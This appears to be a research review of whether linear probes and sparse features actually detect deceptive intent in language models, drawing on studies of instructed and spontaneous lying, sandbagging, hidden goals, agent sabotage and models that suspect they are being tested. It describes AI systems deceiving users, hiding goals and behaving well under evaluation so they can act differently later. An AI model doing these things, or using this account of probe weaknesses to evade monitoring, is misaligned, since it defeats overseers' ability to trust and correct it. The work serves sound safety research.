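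A prompt may change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. But after MASK's role-play prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. If the Qwen prompt did change Gemini's belief about its identity, then Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said "I am Qwen".

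Smith and colleagues trace these problems to how beliefs, desires and actions are related. Knowing two of the three often lets an observer guess the third. Researchers can reasonably assume that an animal wants food and safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure about both beliefs and desires. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are words, so researchers also can't check what it says against what it does.

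Some researchers avoid the problem by using the model's written reasoning to label examples. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. But every deceptive example then contains text about deceiving, and a probe can learn to detect that text. Other researchers try to detect statements the model knows are false, instead of deception. Models produce these more readily, but researchers still need to know what the model believes to label them.

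### Recognising deception, being told to deceive and aiming to deceive

Even with perfect labels, a deception probe could be detecting that the model recognises deception in a text, has been instructed to deceive, or aims to deceive. These often occur together, but none guarantees another.

| Situation | Recognises deception | Told to deceive | Aims to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises *Othello* accurately | Yes | No | No |
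| Receives an instruction to lie but tells the truth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obeys an instruction to mislead a customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides a mistake from its user without any instruction | Probably | No | Yes |

A representation of deception could be very abstract and still serve only to recognize deception. For example, a direction might be active for Iago's lies in English and French, for a wordless comic about a torn-up homework sheet, and for kinds of fraud that were not in the probe's training data. This direction would pass the tests of wording, language and reuse, but it would also be active while the model wrote an honest essay about Iago.

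The three may share part of their representation, because a model needs some concept of deception to understand an instruction to deceive. A probe trained on one could work fairly well on the others but still fail whenever the three don't occur together.

### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which builds on them, describes the training procedure:

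1. Tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, or give it the same prompt with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
2. Insert a fact as the model's response, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", with the same words after both prompts.
3. Discard the last five tokens, so that the text breaks off before it is clear whether the statement will be true.
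4. Record the activation on each remaining response token, and train a linear probe to predict which prompt came before it.

To score a new response, researchers apply the probe to each token and average the results.

Because the response is identical in both conditions, the probe can't learn which facts or words go with deception. It can only learn from the prompt's effect on later activations. But the positive examples contain no deception, since the model didn't choose the words and the text stops before any false statement. The two sets differ only in whether the model was told to play a deceptive person or an honest one.

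Even so, the probes worked in some cases where the model wasn't told to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports AUROCs above 0.96 for them on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). In the insider trading test, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it isn't allowed to use. If it makes the trade, its manager asks whether it had inside information. A probe that detected only explicit instructions to deceive should fail here, so the result is evidence that these probes respond to something broader. Smith and colleagues object that the scenario is itself an elaborate role-play, so it's unclear whether the model means to deceive anyone real.

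Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may detect the topic of deception instead of deception itself. The probes also sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and later work found that they often flagged fiction.

### Honest texts that set off the probes

Gupta and colleagues measured this weakness in two of the original probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One used the instruction pairs, and the other used scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Every text in the stress tests was honest, so any text a probe flagged was a false positive.

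| Honest text | Instruction-pair probe | Role-play probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactual prompts, recital | 87 to 100% | 87 to 100% |
| Alien persona, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% | Below 36% |
| Medieval peasant persona | 4% | 96% |

In the recital test, the model plays an actor who has to say that a grandmother had urgent surgery. In the paraphrase and translation tests, it rewords someone else's excuse about an ankle injury or a sore throat. All three responses contain a deceptive line, so a detector of such lines should have flagged them at similar rates, but the rates differed. This may be because the model speaks as the liar only in the recital test and as an assistant in the other two. The published paraphrases and translations also include honest comments on the task, which could lower the average score over tokens.

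The medieval peasant is the most informative case. In the published example, the character says that the human eye can see evil spirits, which is false but which a real peasant might have believed. The instruction-pair probe flagged only 4% of these responses, so it doesn't simply detect falsehoods or personas. It flagged most sarcasm and most "wrong answers only" games, in which the speaker knows the statement is false but expects the listener to know it too. This pattern would fit a probe that detects statements the speaker knows are false, but the evidence comes mainly from one type of prompt.

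The alien persona is a weaker test than it seems because, in the published example, the alien correctly says that Russia is the largest country, so a probe has no falsehood to detect.

A false positive rate also depends on the threshold, and a threshold that suits ordinary chat may be too low for long, exaggerated jokes. The instruction-pair probe was also used differently from how it was trained: it learned from unfinished statements, but Gupta and colleagues averaged its scores over whole responses. Because the tests contain no deceptive texts, they can't show whether the probes would score a deceptive recital higher than a harmless one. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these probes and conditions.

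### Do instruction pairs capture intent?

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues that instruction pairs capture deceptive intent. Its main experiment used 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. An analysis of variance then estimated how much of the variation in performance each factor explained.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
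|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The paper argues that new facts change only the content of the statements, while a new instruction pair changes the kind of deceptive intent. Because changing the pair matters far more than changing the facts, it concludes that the probes detect intent.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the percentages. Changing the instruction pair changes the contrast the probe learns, so it would have a large effect even if the probe detected only the instruction. The percentages also depend on how much each factor varied. The study used 57 instruction pairs, including seven about harmless behaviour such as joking, but only three layers. If two pairs score 0.90 and 0.86 on average, and the choice of layer moves the score up or down by 0.02, pair and layer each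 explain half of the variance. If the second pair scored 0.50 instead, the pair would explain 99%, although the layer's effect on the score would be unchanged.

The best probe varied from test to test. Sixteen of the pairs targeted specific types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and white lies. Over ten test sets of deceptive and honest responses, the probe from the original pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the single probe that did best on a small validation set reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 targeted probes separately for each test set raised the mean to 0.797.

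This last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each test after seeing the results. To check how much of the gain was luck, they chose the best probe on half of each test and evaluated it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so the match between probes and tests is partly real. The best probe changed most often on tests where all the probes did badly.

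The researchers also generated new examples of each type of deception. The matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the original pair in 12. But they produced these examples by telling the model to deceive in each way, in different words from the training prompts. A probe that detects instructions to be evasive would succeed on this test without detecting any aim.

The two papers' results are compatible. Gupta and colleagues tested the original probes, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also reports that the original pair flags harmless fiction. In one of its examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully admits that the company knew about a software problem. The original probe flags the admission, while a probe for overt lies correctly does not. The paper suggests that the overt-lie probe may be detecting whether the statement is false. If so, its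 success is hard to reconcile with the claim that the pairs capture intent.

However, scores from the probes built on the seven harmless pairs, which included joking and role-play, correlated with one another and formed a group separate from the deception probes. This suggests that the deception probes don't simply respond to any unusual instruction. Running the 16 targeted probes on the sarcasm and recital texts would test the claim about intent more directly. Until then, the safest description is that instruction pairs yield directions associated with being told to be dishonest, and that these directions partly overlap with whatever is active when a model deceives without being told to.

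### Deception without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) measured this overlap in Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also instructed the model to be honest, to make something up (fabrication) or to leave something out (omission). In the spontaneous set, the prompt gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model judged whether the response was deceptive.

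On the response tokens at layer 35, the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01. Spontaneous and instructed deception therefore have something in common, but their directions are still about 60 degrees apart.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
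|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous responses | Instructed responses | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous responses | Spontaneous responses | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed prompts (last token) | Spontaneous responses | 89.3% | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous prompts (last token) | Spontaneous prompts (last token) | 53.0% | 0.604 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive texts, so guessing scores 50%. Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than probes trained on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so the probe has to learn something more general. A simpler possibility is that a probe trained on instructed examples can rely partly on the effect of the instruction, which is absent from spontaneous examples.

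Transfer was much worse when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed responses correctly classified 99.5% of the honest responses in the spontaneous set, but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions.

The last row of the table gives particular reason to doubt that the probe detects the model's aims. If the model had decided to deceive before it began to answer, we might expect a probe to detect this at the end of the prompt, but accuracy there was barely above chance. The signal appeared only once the response was under way, when the activations may also reflect that the answer contradicts or omits the fact in the prompt. That is closer to known falsehood than to intent. Testing the probe on responses in which the model misread the fact and sincerely got it wrong would help separate the two.

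In steering, directions from the last prompt token changed behaviour most, even though the spontaneous probe was nearly useless there. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 45.9. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the larger effect, raising the score from 49.7 to 87.8, compared with 75.5 for the instructed direction.

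Subtracting the instructed direction made 96.55% of responses honest in scenarios that had originally led to fabrication, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. These percentages correspond to 28 and 25 out of 29, so the sample was probably small. Random directions also made 35% honest, which shows that a large perturbation can easily interrupt a lie even when its direction is random.

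### Lies of different types

Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains lies with different subjects and motives. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four Liars' Bench datasets and added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to the benchmark's usual training data. The table shows the AUROC of a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B at two depths.

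| What the model lies about | 20% of the way through | 66% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a question that could help someone cause harm | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

An AUROC of 0.14 is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe consistently ranked the honest responses as more deceptive than the lies, and at its default threshold it caught no more than 1% of the lies. A separate probe, trained on half of the same dataset and reading the model's activations after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half, so the model did contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

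Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. But the probe may instead have learned to associate cautious replies with honesty. In this dataset, the lie is a safe-sounding denial and the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would rank them backwards even without an inverted concept of deception. The effect was weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where the same type of probe scored 0.35.

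No single type of lie was the best training data for every dataset. At the shallower layer, training on exaggeration worked best for lies about identity, fabrication for harmful questions, and omission for denials of hazardous knowledge. Training on all three types together was never best. This fits the finding that targeted instruction pairs beat a general pair. Mixing types may also have left too few examples of each.

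Using SAE features didn't improve the probes either. On Gemma 2 27B, linear probes on SAE features scored 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 on the four datasets, while probes on the activations themselves scored 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35. This suggests that the autoencoder hadn't isolated a clean feature for lying, since a probe should have been able to use one.

### Features labelled as deception

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) looked for individual features in Qwen3-4B. A transcoder is closely related to a sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the output of one of the model's multilayer perceptrons by passing the input through a sparse set of features. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer affect those in the next.

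The paper defines deception as deliberately withholding information because of an explicit instruction. In a typical prompt, the system message contains a secret word and a statement that it "needs to stay hidden", and the user asks for the word. Any response that doesn't reveal the word counts as deceptive, including an open refusal such as "I can't tell you", which misleads nobody.

Lim and colleagues started from words in the prompts such as "private", "hidden" and "confidential". They traced the features connected to these words, kept those that seemed to concern concealment, secrecy or negation, and checked that steering them changed the response. This method was likely to find features for secrecy whether or not the model also had one for deception.

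The feature names support this. Of the 112 entries in the published list, 53 contain "secret", "secrets", "secretive" or "secrecy", and only two mention deception. The others include "data privacy", "negation", "obscure" and "reveal". One feature appears three times under slightly different names. Many entries are in the first few layers and are labeled just "secret", which suggests that they respond to the word itself.

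Steering the ten most common features made Qwen reveal the word more reliably than it made Qwen withhold it. Pushing the features down made Qwen reveal the word in every case where it had kept it hidden. Pushing them up made it withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had originally revealed it, and made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it hidden. The steering was very strong, multiplying each feature's natural activation by 6 or by −4. These results are good evidence that the features influence whether Qwen keeps a secret when told to, but little evidence about whether it has a feature for trying to create a false belief.

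### Models that suspect a test

All of these experiments use artificial situations, and a model may notice. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. Except for Gemma, the models rated most parts of the benchmark much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked to guess the most likely job of whoever wrote a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher" for MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. Smith and colleagues point out that their questions may have prompted some of this suspicion.

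Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. For the same reason, the emotion study ran its blackmail test on an earlier version of its model.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can inflate a deception probe's score if that suspicion is more common in one class of test examples than in the other. Suppose the model suspects a test in 90% of the deceptive examples, which come from dramatic invented scenarios, and in 10% of the honest ones, which come from ordinary chats. A probe that detected only suspicion would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90, but it would miss a model that deceived a real user without suspecting a test.

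If the model suspects a test in almost every example, the probe can't use suspicion to separate deceptive examples from honest ones. But the results then show how the probe works on a model that thinks it may be under observation, and the probe may work differently in ordinary use.

Labels can also be wrong when a system suspects it is being tested. Smith and colleagues describe a system that behaves helpfully during testing so that it can act differently after release. Such a system might answer every question truthfully to gain its evaluators' trust. Its answers would be labeled "honest", so if a probe detected its intent to deceive, the detection would be counted as a false positive.

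## Choosing measures that separate intent from its correlates

A deception probe might still work on paraphrased and translated text, but also respond to some honest jokes and have a weak effect in steering experiments. Researchers have to interpret these results together to decide what the probe detects. Psychologists have long faced the same problem, because they can't observe a trait like honesty directly either.

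### Convergent and discriminant validity

A measure should agree with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with measures of different concepts (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed testing both at once by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations.

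One example uses data from 1934 on schoolchildren's honesty, courtesy, poise and drive. Classmates rated each child on these traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The honesty ratings correlated 0.74 with the courtesy ratings, but only 0.12 with the word-association scores for honesty. The classmates may mostly have rated how much they liked each child. The word-association test was also unreliable, but that alone would still have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.55.

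Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Two methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly more than chance.
2. They should agree more than measures of different traits by different methods.
3. They should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

The honesty scores fail the second and third requirements.

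The way researchers train a probe can affect its scores as much as the concept does. To check this, they could train one probe for deception and one for falsehood on pairs of instructions, and another of each on stories. The two deception probes should agree with each other more than either agrees with the falsehood probe trained on the same kind of data. Otherwise, the scores mostly reflect the training data.

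Researchers often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Gupta and colleagues add that four of the nine safety benchmarks in the review's data did not define their target. They recommend testing deception probes on statements that are false but not deceptive, such as hallucinations and sarcasm, to establish discriminant validity.

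### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model playing a pupil who deceives a teacher writes "I'm not lying, the dog ate my homework", although the pupil owns no dog. A probe gives this text a high score. The table shows what five explanations of that score predict for each test. The last row lists the explanations that each test does not rule out as rivals to the claim that the probe detects an aim to mislead.

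| Explanation | Word injection into a recipe | Paraphrase without telltale words | Translation | Similar role-play about insurance fraud | Layer depth | Narrower features in the hierarchy | Steering upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious words | Score rises | Score falls | Falls only if it follows spelling | High if the words recur | Readable at layer 0 | Single words | More such words |
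| False content | No change | High | High | High | Usually later | Kinds of false claim | More false statements |
| Role-play framing | No change | High | High | High | No clear prediction | Kinds of character | More acting |
| Deception as a topic | May rise | High | High | High | Often layer 0 | Fraud, affairs, spying | More talk of deception |
| Aim to mislead | No change | High | High | High | Usually later | Kinds of deceit | More misleading answers, true or false |
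| *Rivals left standing* | False content, role-play | False content, role-play, topic | False content, role-play, topic, often words | All four | False content, role-play | Topic | False content, if the researcher counts only lies |

Paraphrase, translation and the new role-play do little to distinguish the explanations because they keep the falsehood, the role-play and the topic together. A new combination is informative only if it separates them, for example by moving the lie out of the role-play.

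Layer depth and feature hierarchy give only hints about whether a feature represents intent. Aims and falsehoods can both become readable in late layers, and a broad feature that includes narrower ones for fraud and spying could represent either a subject or a kind of behaviour. Steering can distinguish more of these explanations, provided that the researcher checks the model's output for misleading true statements as well as lies.

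No test can separate two explanations if they make the same prediction for every text. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two labels in the training data perfect aliasing, and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

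In conversations with rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true bit. For a Gemma 2 9B model trained to play the game, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of only 0.006 as a detector of the true bit, and therefore 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. The low score doesn't mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth, because a probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly. That probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but its success shows that the information was still there.

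### The same words with different aims

The most useful cases for testing intent keep the words fixed and change the speaker's aim. The first four rows below all use the false sentence "The dog ate my homework", and the last two use a true one, "My dog loves chewing paper". The scores are invented and show the share of texts that an imaginary probe flags.

| Case | Known to be false | Role-play | Aim to mislead | Flagged (invented) |
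|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil who owns no dog lies to the teacher | Yes | No | Yes | 90% |
| A pupil wrongly but sincerely blames the dog | No | No | No | 12% |
| An actor recites the line on stage | Yes | Yes | No | 71% |
| A pupil says it in a game of "wrong answers only" | Yes | No | No | 84% |
| An actor recites a different line, which is true | No | Yes | No | 8% |
| A pupil tells the teacher about the dog's habit to suggest a false excuse | No | No | Yes | 31% |
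| A pupil tells a vet about the same habit | No | No | No | 6% |

Suppose the imaginary probe has already done well on the other tests. Inserting suspicious words into recipes raised the share flagged only from 2% to 4%, so those words don't explain the signal. The probe also flagged 91% of lies reworded without those words and 88% of lies in French. It flagged only 9% of honest news reports about fraud, so the topic is unlikely to explain the signal either. A researcher who stopped testing here might conclude that the probe detects deceptive intent.

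Across the seven cases, however, the probe's flags best match statements that the speaker knows are false, a property missing from the list of explanations. This property gives a balanced accuracy of 84%, compared with 75% for false content, 62% for an aim to mislead, and 47% for role-play. A probe that detected an aim to mislead should flag only the lie and the misleading truth. This probe flags an average of 60.5% of those two cases and correctly leaves 63.8% of the other five unflagged, and the mean of those two rates is the 62% balanced accuracy.

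The imaginary probe therefore appears to detect mostly known falsehoods, but this conclusion is provisional because another property might fit even better. Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can show that a measure differs from particular other traits, but never from all of them.

Von Klinski and colleagues found that probes meant to measure truthfulness may instead track compliance with instructions. They asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the requested format. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answers that followed instructions as more truthful. The remaining probe ranked answers backwards on some other tests. Their own probe, whose training included instructions to give wrong answers, ranked every pair correctly.

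Their probe shows why the definition has to come first. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a sincere flat-earther. Flagging the flat-earther is correct under that definition, but it would be a false positive for a detector of deceptive intent.

### Building such cases for a language model

If two texts are identical, something else has to make one deceptive and the other honest. This could be the context, as in the stories about the pupil. But the probe might respond to words in that context, so each case needs several contexts with different wording.

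Another option is to change the model. *Telling FIBS* compares two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model that both deny having a particular hidden goal. The denial is true for one version and a lie for the other, and the transcripts have the same structure. The paper's most flexible probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand, they flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

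A detector could also pass such a test by recognising which model it is reading. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied text-based detectors of sandbagging in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detectors caught 89% of cases when the texts came from several models, but only 2% when the texts being compared came from the same model.

*Telling FIBS* also includes the reverse test, which keeps the model fixed and changes the goal it denies. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of eight models. The probe can't rely on the model's identity here, but it might rely on the name of the goal. A probe that passes both tests is therefore more convincing than a probe that passes only one.

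A third experiment used a single model, whose system prompt identified the user as either an enterprise or a free customer. With enterprise customers, the model steered users who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a false positive rate of 2%. With free customers, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials of the same goal. *Telling FIBS* suggests that the model, in its role for free customers, may not believe it has the goal. This would explain the low scores, but ruling out a missed lie would require independent evidence of what the model believes.

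These tests separate lies from honest denials, but they can't show whether a measure is detecting known falsehoods or an aim to mislead, because every lie tested has both properties. The paper's goal is only to detect known falsehoods. To separate the two, the tests would also need false denials made as part of an agreed game and true statements meant to mislead.

In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested misleading truths. In a well-known example from the American court case Bronston v. United States, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one, which was true, but he had also had personal accounts.

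Berger trained truth probes on three models and tested them on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on isolated statements flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading truths and 23% of the honest answers. A probe trained and tested on statements that each followed a question flagged 84% of the lies, 74% of the misleading truths and 7% of the honest answers.

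The second probe seems to detect something besides falsehood, but that something may be irrelevance. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. An equally irrelevant answer that leaves no false impression would be a useful control.

Berger also proposes looking for the model's representation of what its listener believes. A detector could then compare the belief an answer will produce with what the model represents as true. This would cover both lies and misleading truths. The detector would still need a test of intention like the one by Ward and colleagues, because a speaker can foresee a misunderstanding without wanting it.

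### An order of work

The first tests below take fairly little work and can rule out a claim early. The later ones require carefully written texts or many runs of the model.

| Step | What to report | Result that should stop the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the aim and have two people label the texts separately | How often they agree | They often disagree about which texts are deceptive |
| 2. Classify the texts by words, length and tone alone | AUROC, next to the probe's | The probe does no better |
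| 3. Insert suspicious words into harmless texts, with random words as a control | Change in score for each | Suspicious words raise the score about as much as real lies do |
| 4. Test honest role-play and honest texts about deception | False positive rate for each type | The probe flags them about as often as lies |
| 5. Test the same words with different aims | Share flagged in every case | Mistakes, recitals or games score like lies, or misleading truths score like honest ones |
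| 6. Paraphrase, translate and use new settings | AUROC and false positive rate for each | The probe fails on a form that the claim covers |
| 7. Steer and ablate | Effects on lies, misleading truths and unrelated tasks, compared with random directions | No specific effect, if the claim is that the model uses this direction |

A failure at step 5 rules out the claim about intent, but a narrower claim may still hold, as with the imaginary probe. The table omits layer depth and hierarchy because they don't distinguish between the explanations. Step 7 matters only for causal claims. Jayabahu's second probe read the true bit perfectly, but at the strengths tested on that model, steering along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

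Researchers should train the probe once and use the same weights and threshold in every step. Jayabahu compared one fixed probe with probes retrained for each of 14 prompts. For one prompt, both probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals the fixed probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.986 and the retrained probe's was 0.080. A researcher who had only the retrained probe might have mistaken a change in the probe for a change in the model. A fixed probe can also fail when the task changes, so both are worth reporting.

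A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will be useful at a realistic threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. Even at 1%, if errors on different turns were independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

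Small errors in setting the threshold matter too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the best-known experiment with linear deception probes, which had reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. After they corrected the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

### When measures disagree

Campbell and Fiske give three possible reasons why two measures of a trait disagree. Both measures may fail, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing.

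All three could apply to *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether they had lied in a conversation. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types.

Poor labels may be part of the reason, because about 25% of them changed when another model reviewed them. The detectors may also have learned superficial patterns. Training them on false denials of one ability helped them detect deliberately weak chess moves, which also involve a pretended inability. Training them on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lies did. Finally, the model may have no general representation of lying.

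Cases with the same words but different aims could help decide between the last two explanations. If a detector trained on one type of lie also flags honest mistakes and games of that type, it has probably learned the surface pattern. If it distinguishes the aims within its own type but fails on other types, the model may represent several kinds of deception separately. A set of narrow detectors would then be better than one general detector.

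More varied training data can also help. *Telling FIBS* used 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and its probes were still improving at the largest training size. But a flexible probe could improve by learning many separate patterns, so good performance across many types of lie wouldn't prove that those types share one representation.

### When a detector of a correlate is still useful

A detector can catch harmful behaviour without measuring intent. Smith and colleagues compare this to interrogation, which can work because people are often stressed when they lie, even though they can lie without stress.

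*Telling FIBS* uses known falsehoods in a similar way. Its agents had an ordinary task and were sometimes told to carry out a hidden one too. After each step, the researchers asked whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and filled in the answer "No". If the agent had worked on the hidden task, that answer was false, so the probe could detect the sabotage. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

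An earlier detector, in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), used a model's answers to unrelated questions. Its scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie *later*. The detector could therefore flag a model that was prone to lie but hadn't yet done so, which is a false positive for a lie detector but could be a helpful warning.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one auditing tool among many. In that case, detecting a correlate such as general misbehaviour may be enough. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal" with at least 95% confidence. Gupta and colleagues likewise argue that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation, but not a claim about why a model behaves as it does.

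Even the weaker use works only while the correlation lasts. A detector of known falsehoods would become less useful if a model learned to mislead people with true statements. Developers who rely on such a detector should keep testing it on new models and look separately for deception it can't detect.

Testing the strong hope is also circular, because researchers can check whether a detector reveals a model's hidden belief only if they already have another way to detect that belief. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to lie and verified the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other detectors reached 0.50 to 0.65. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in the reasoning.

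*Telling FIBS* got much better results from probes on most of the seven models it took from that work. However, it kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the model's reasoning, so its scores are weak evidence of how well probes detect lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.
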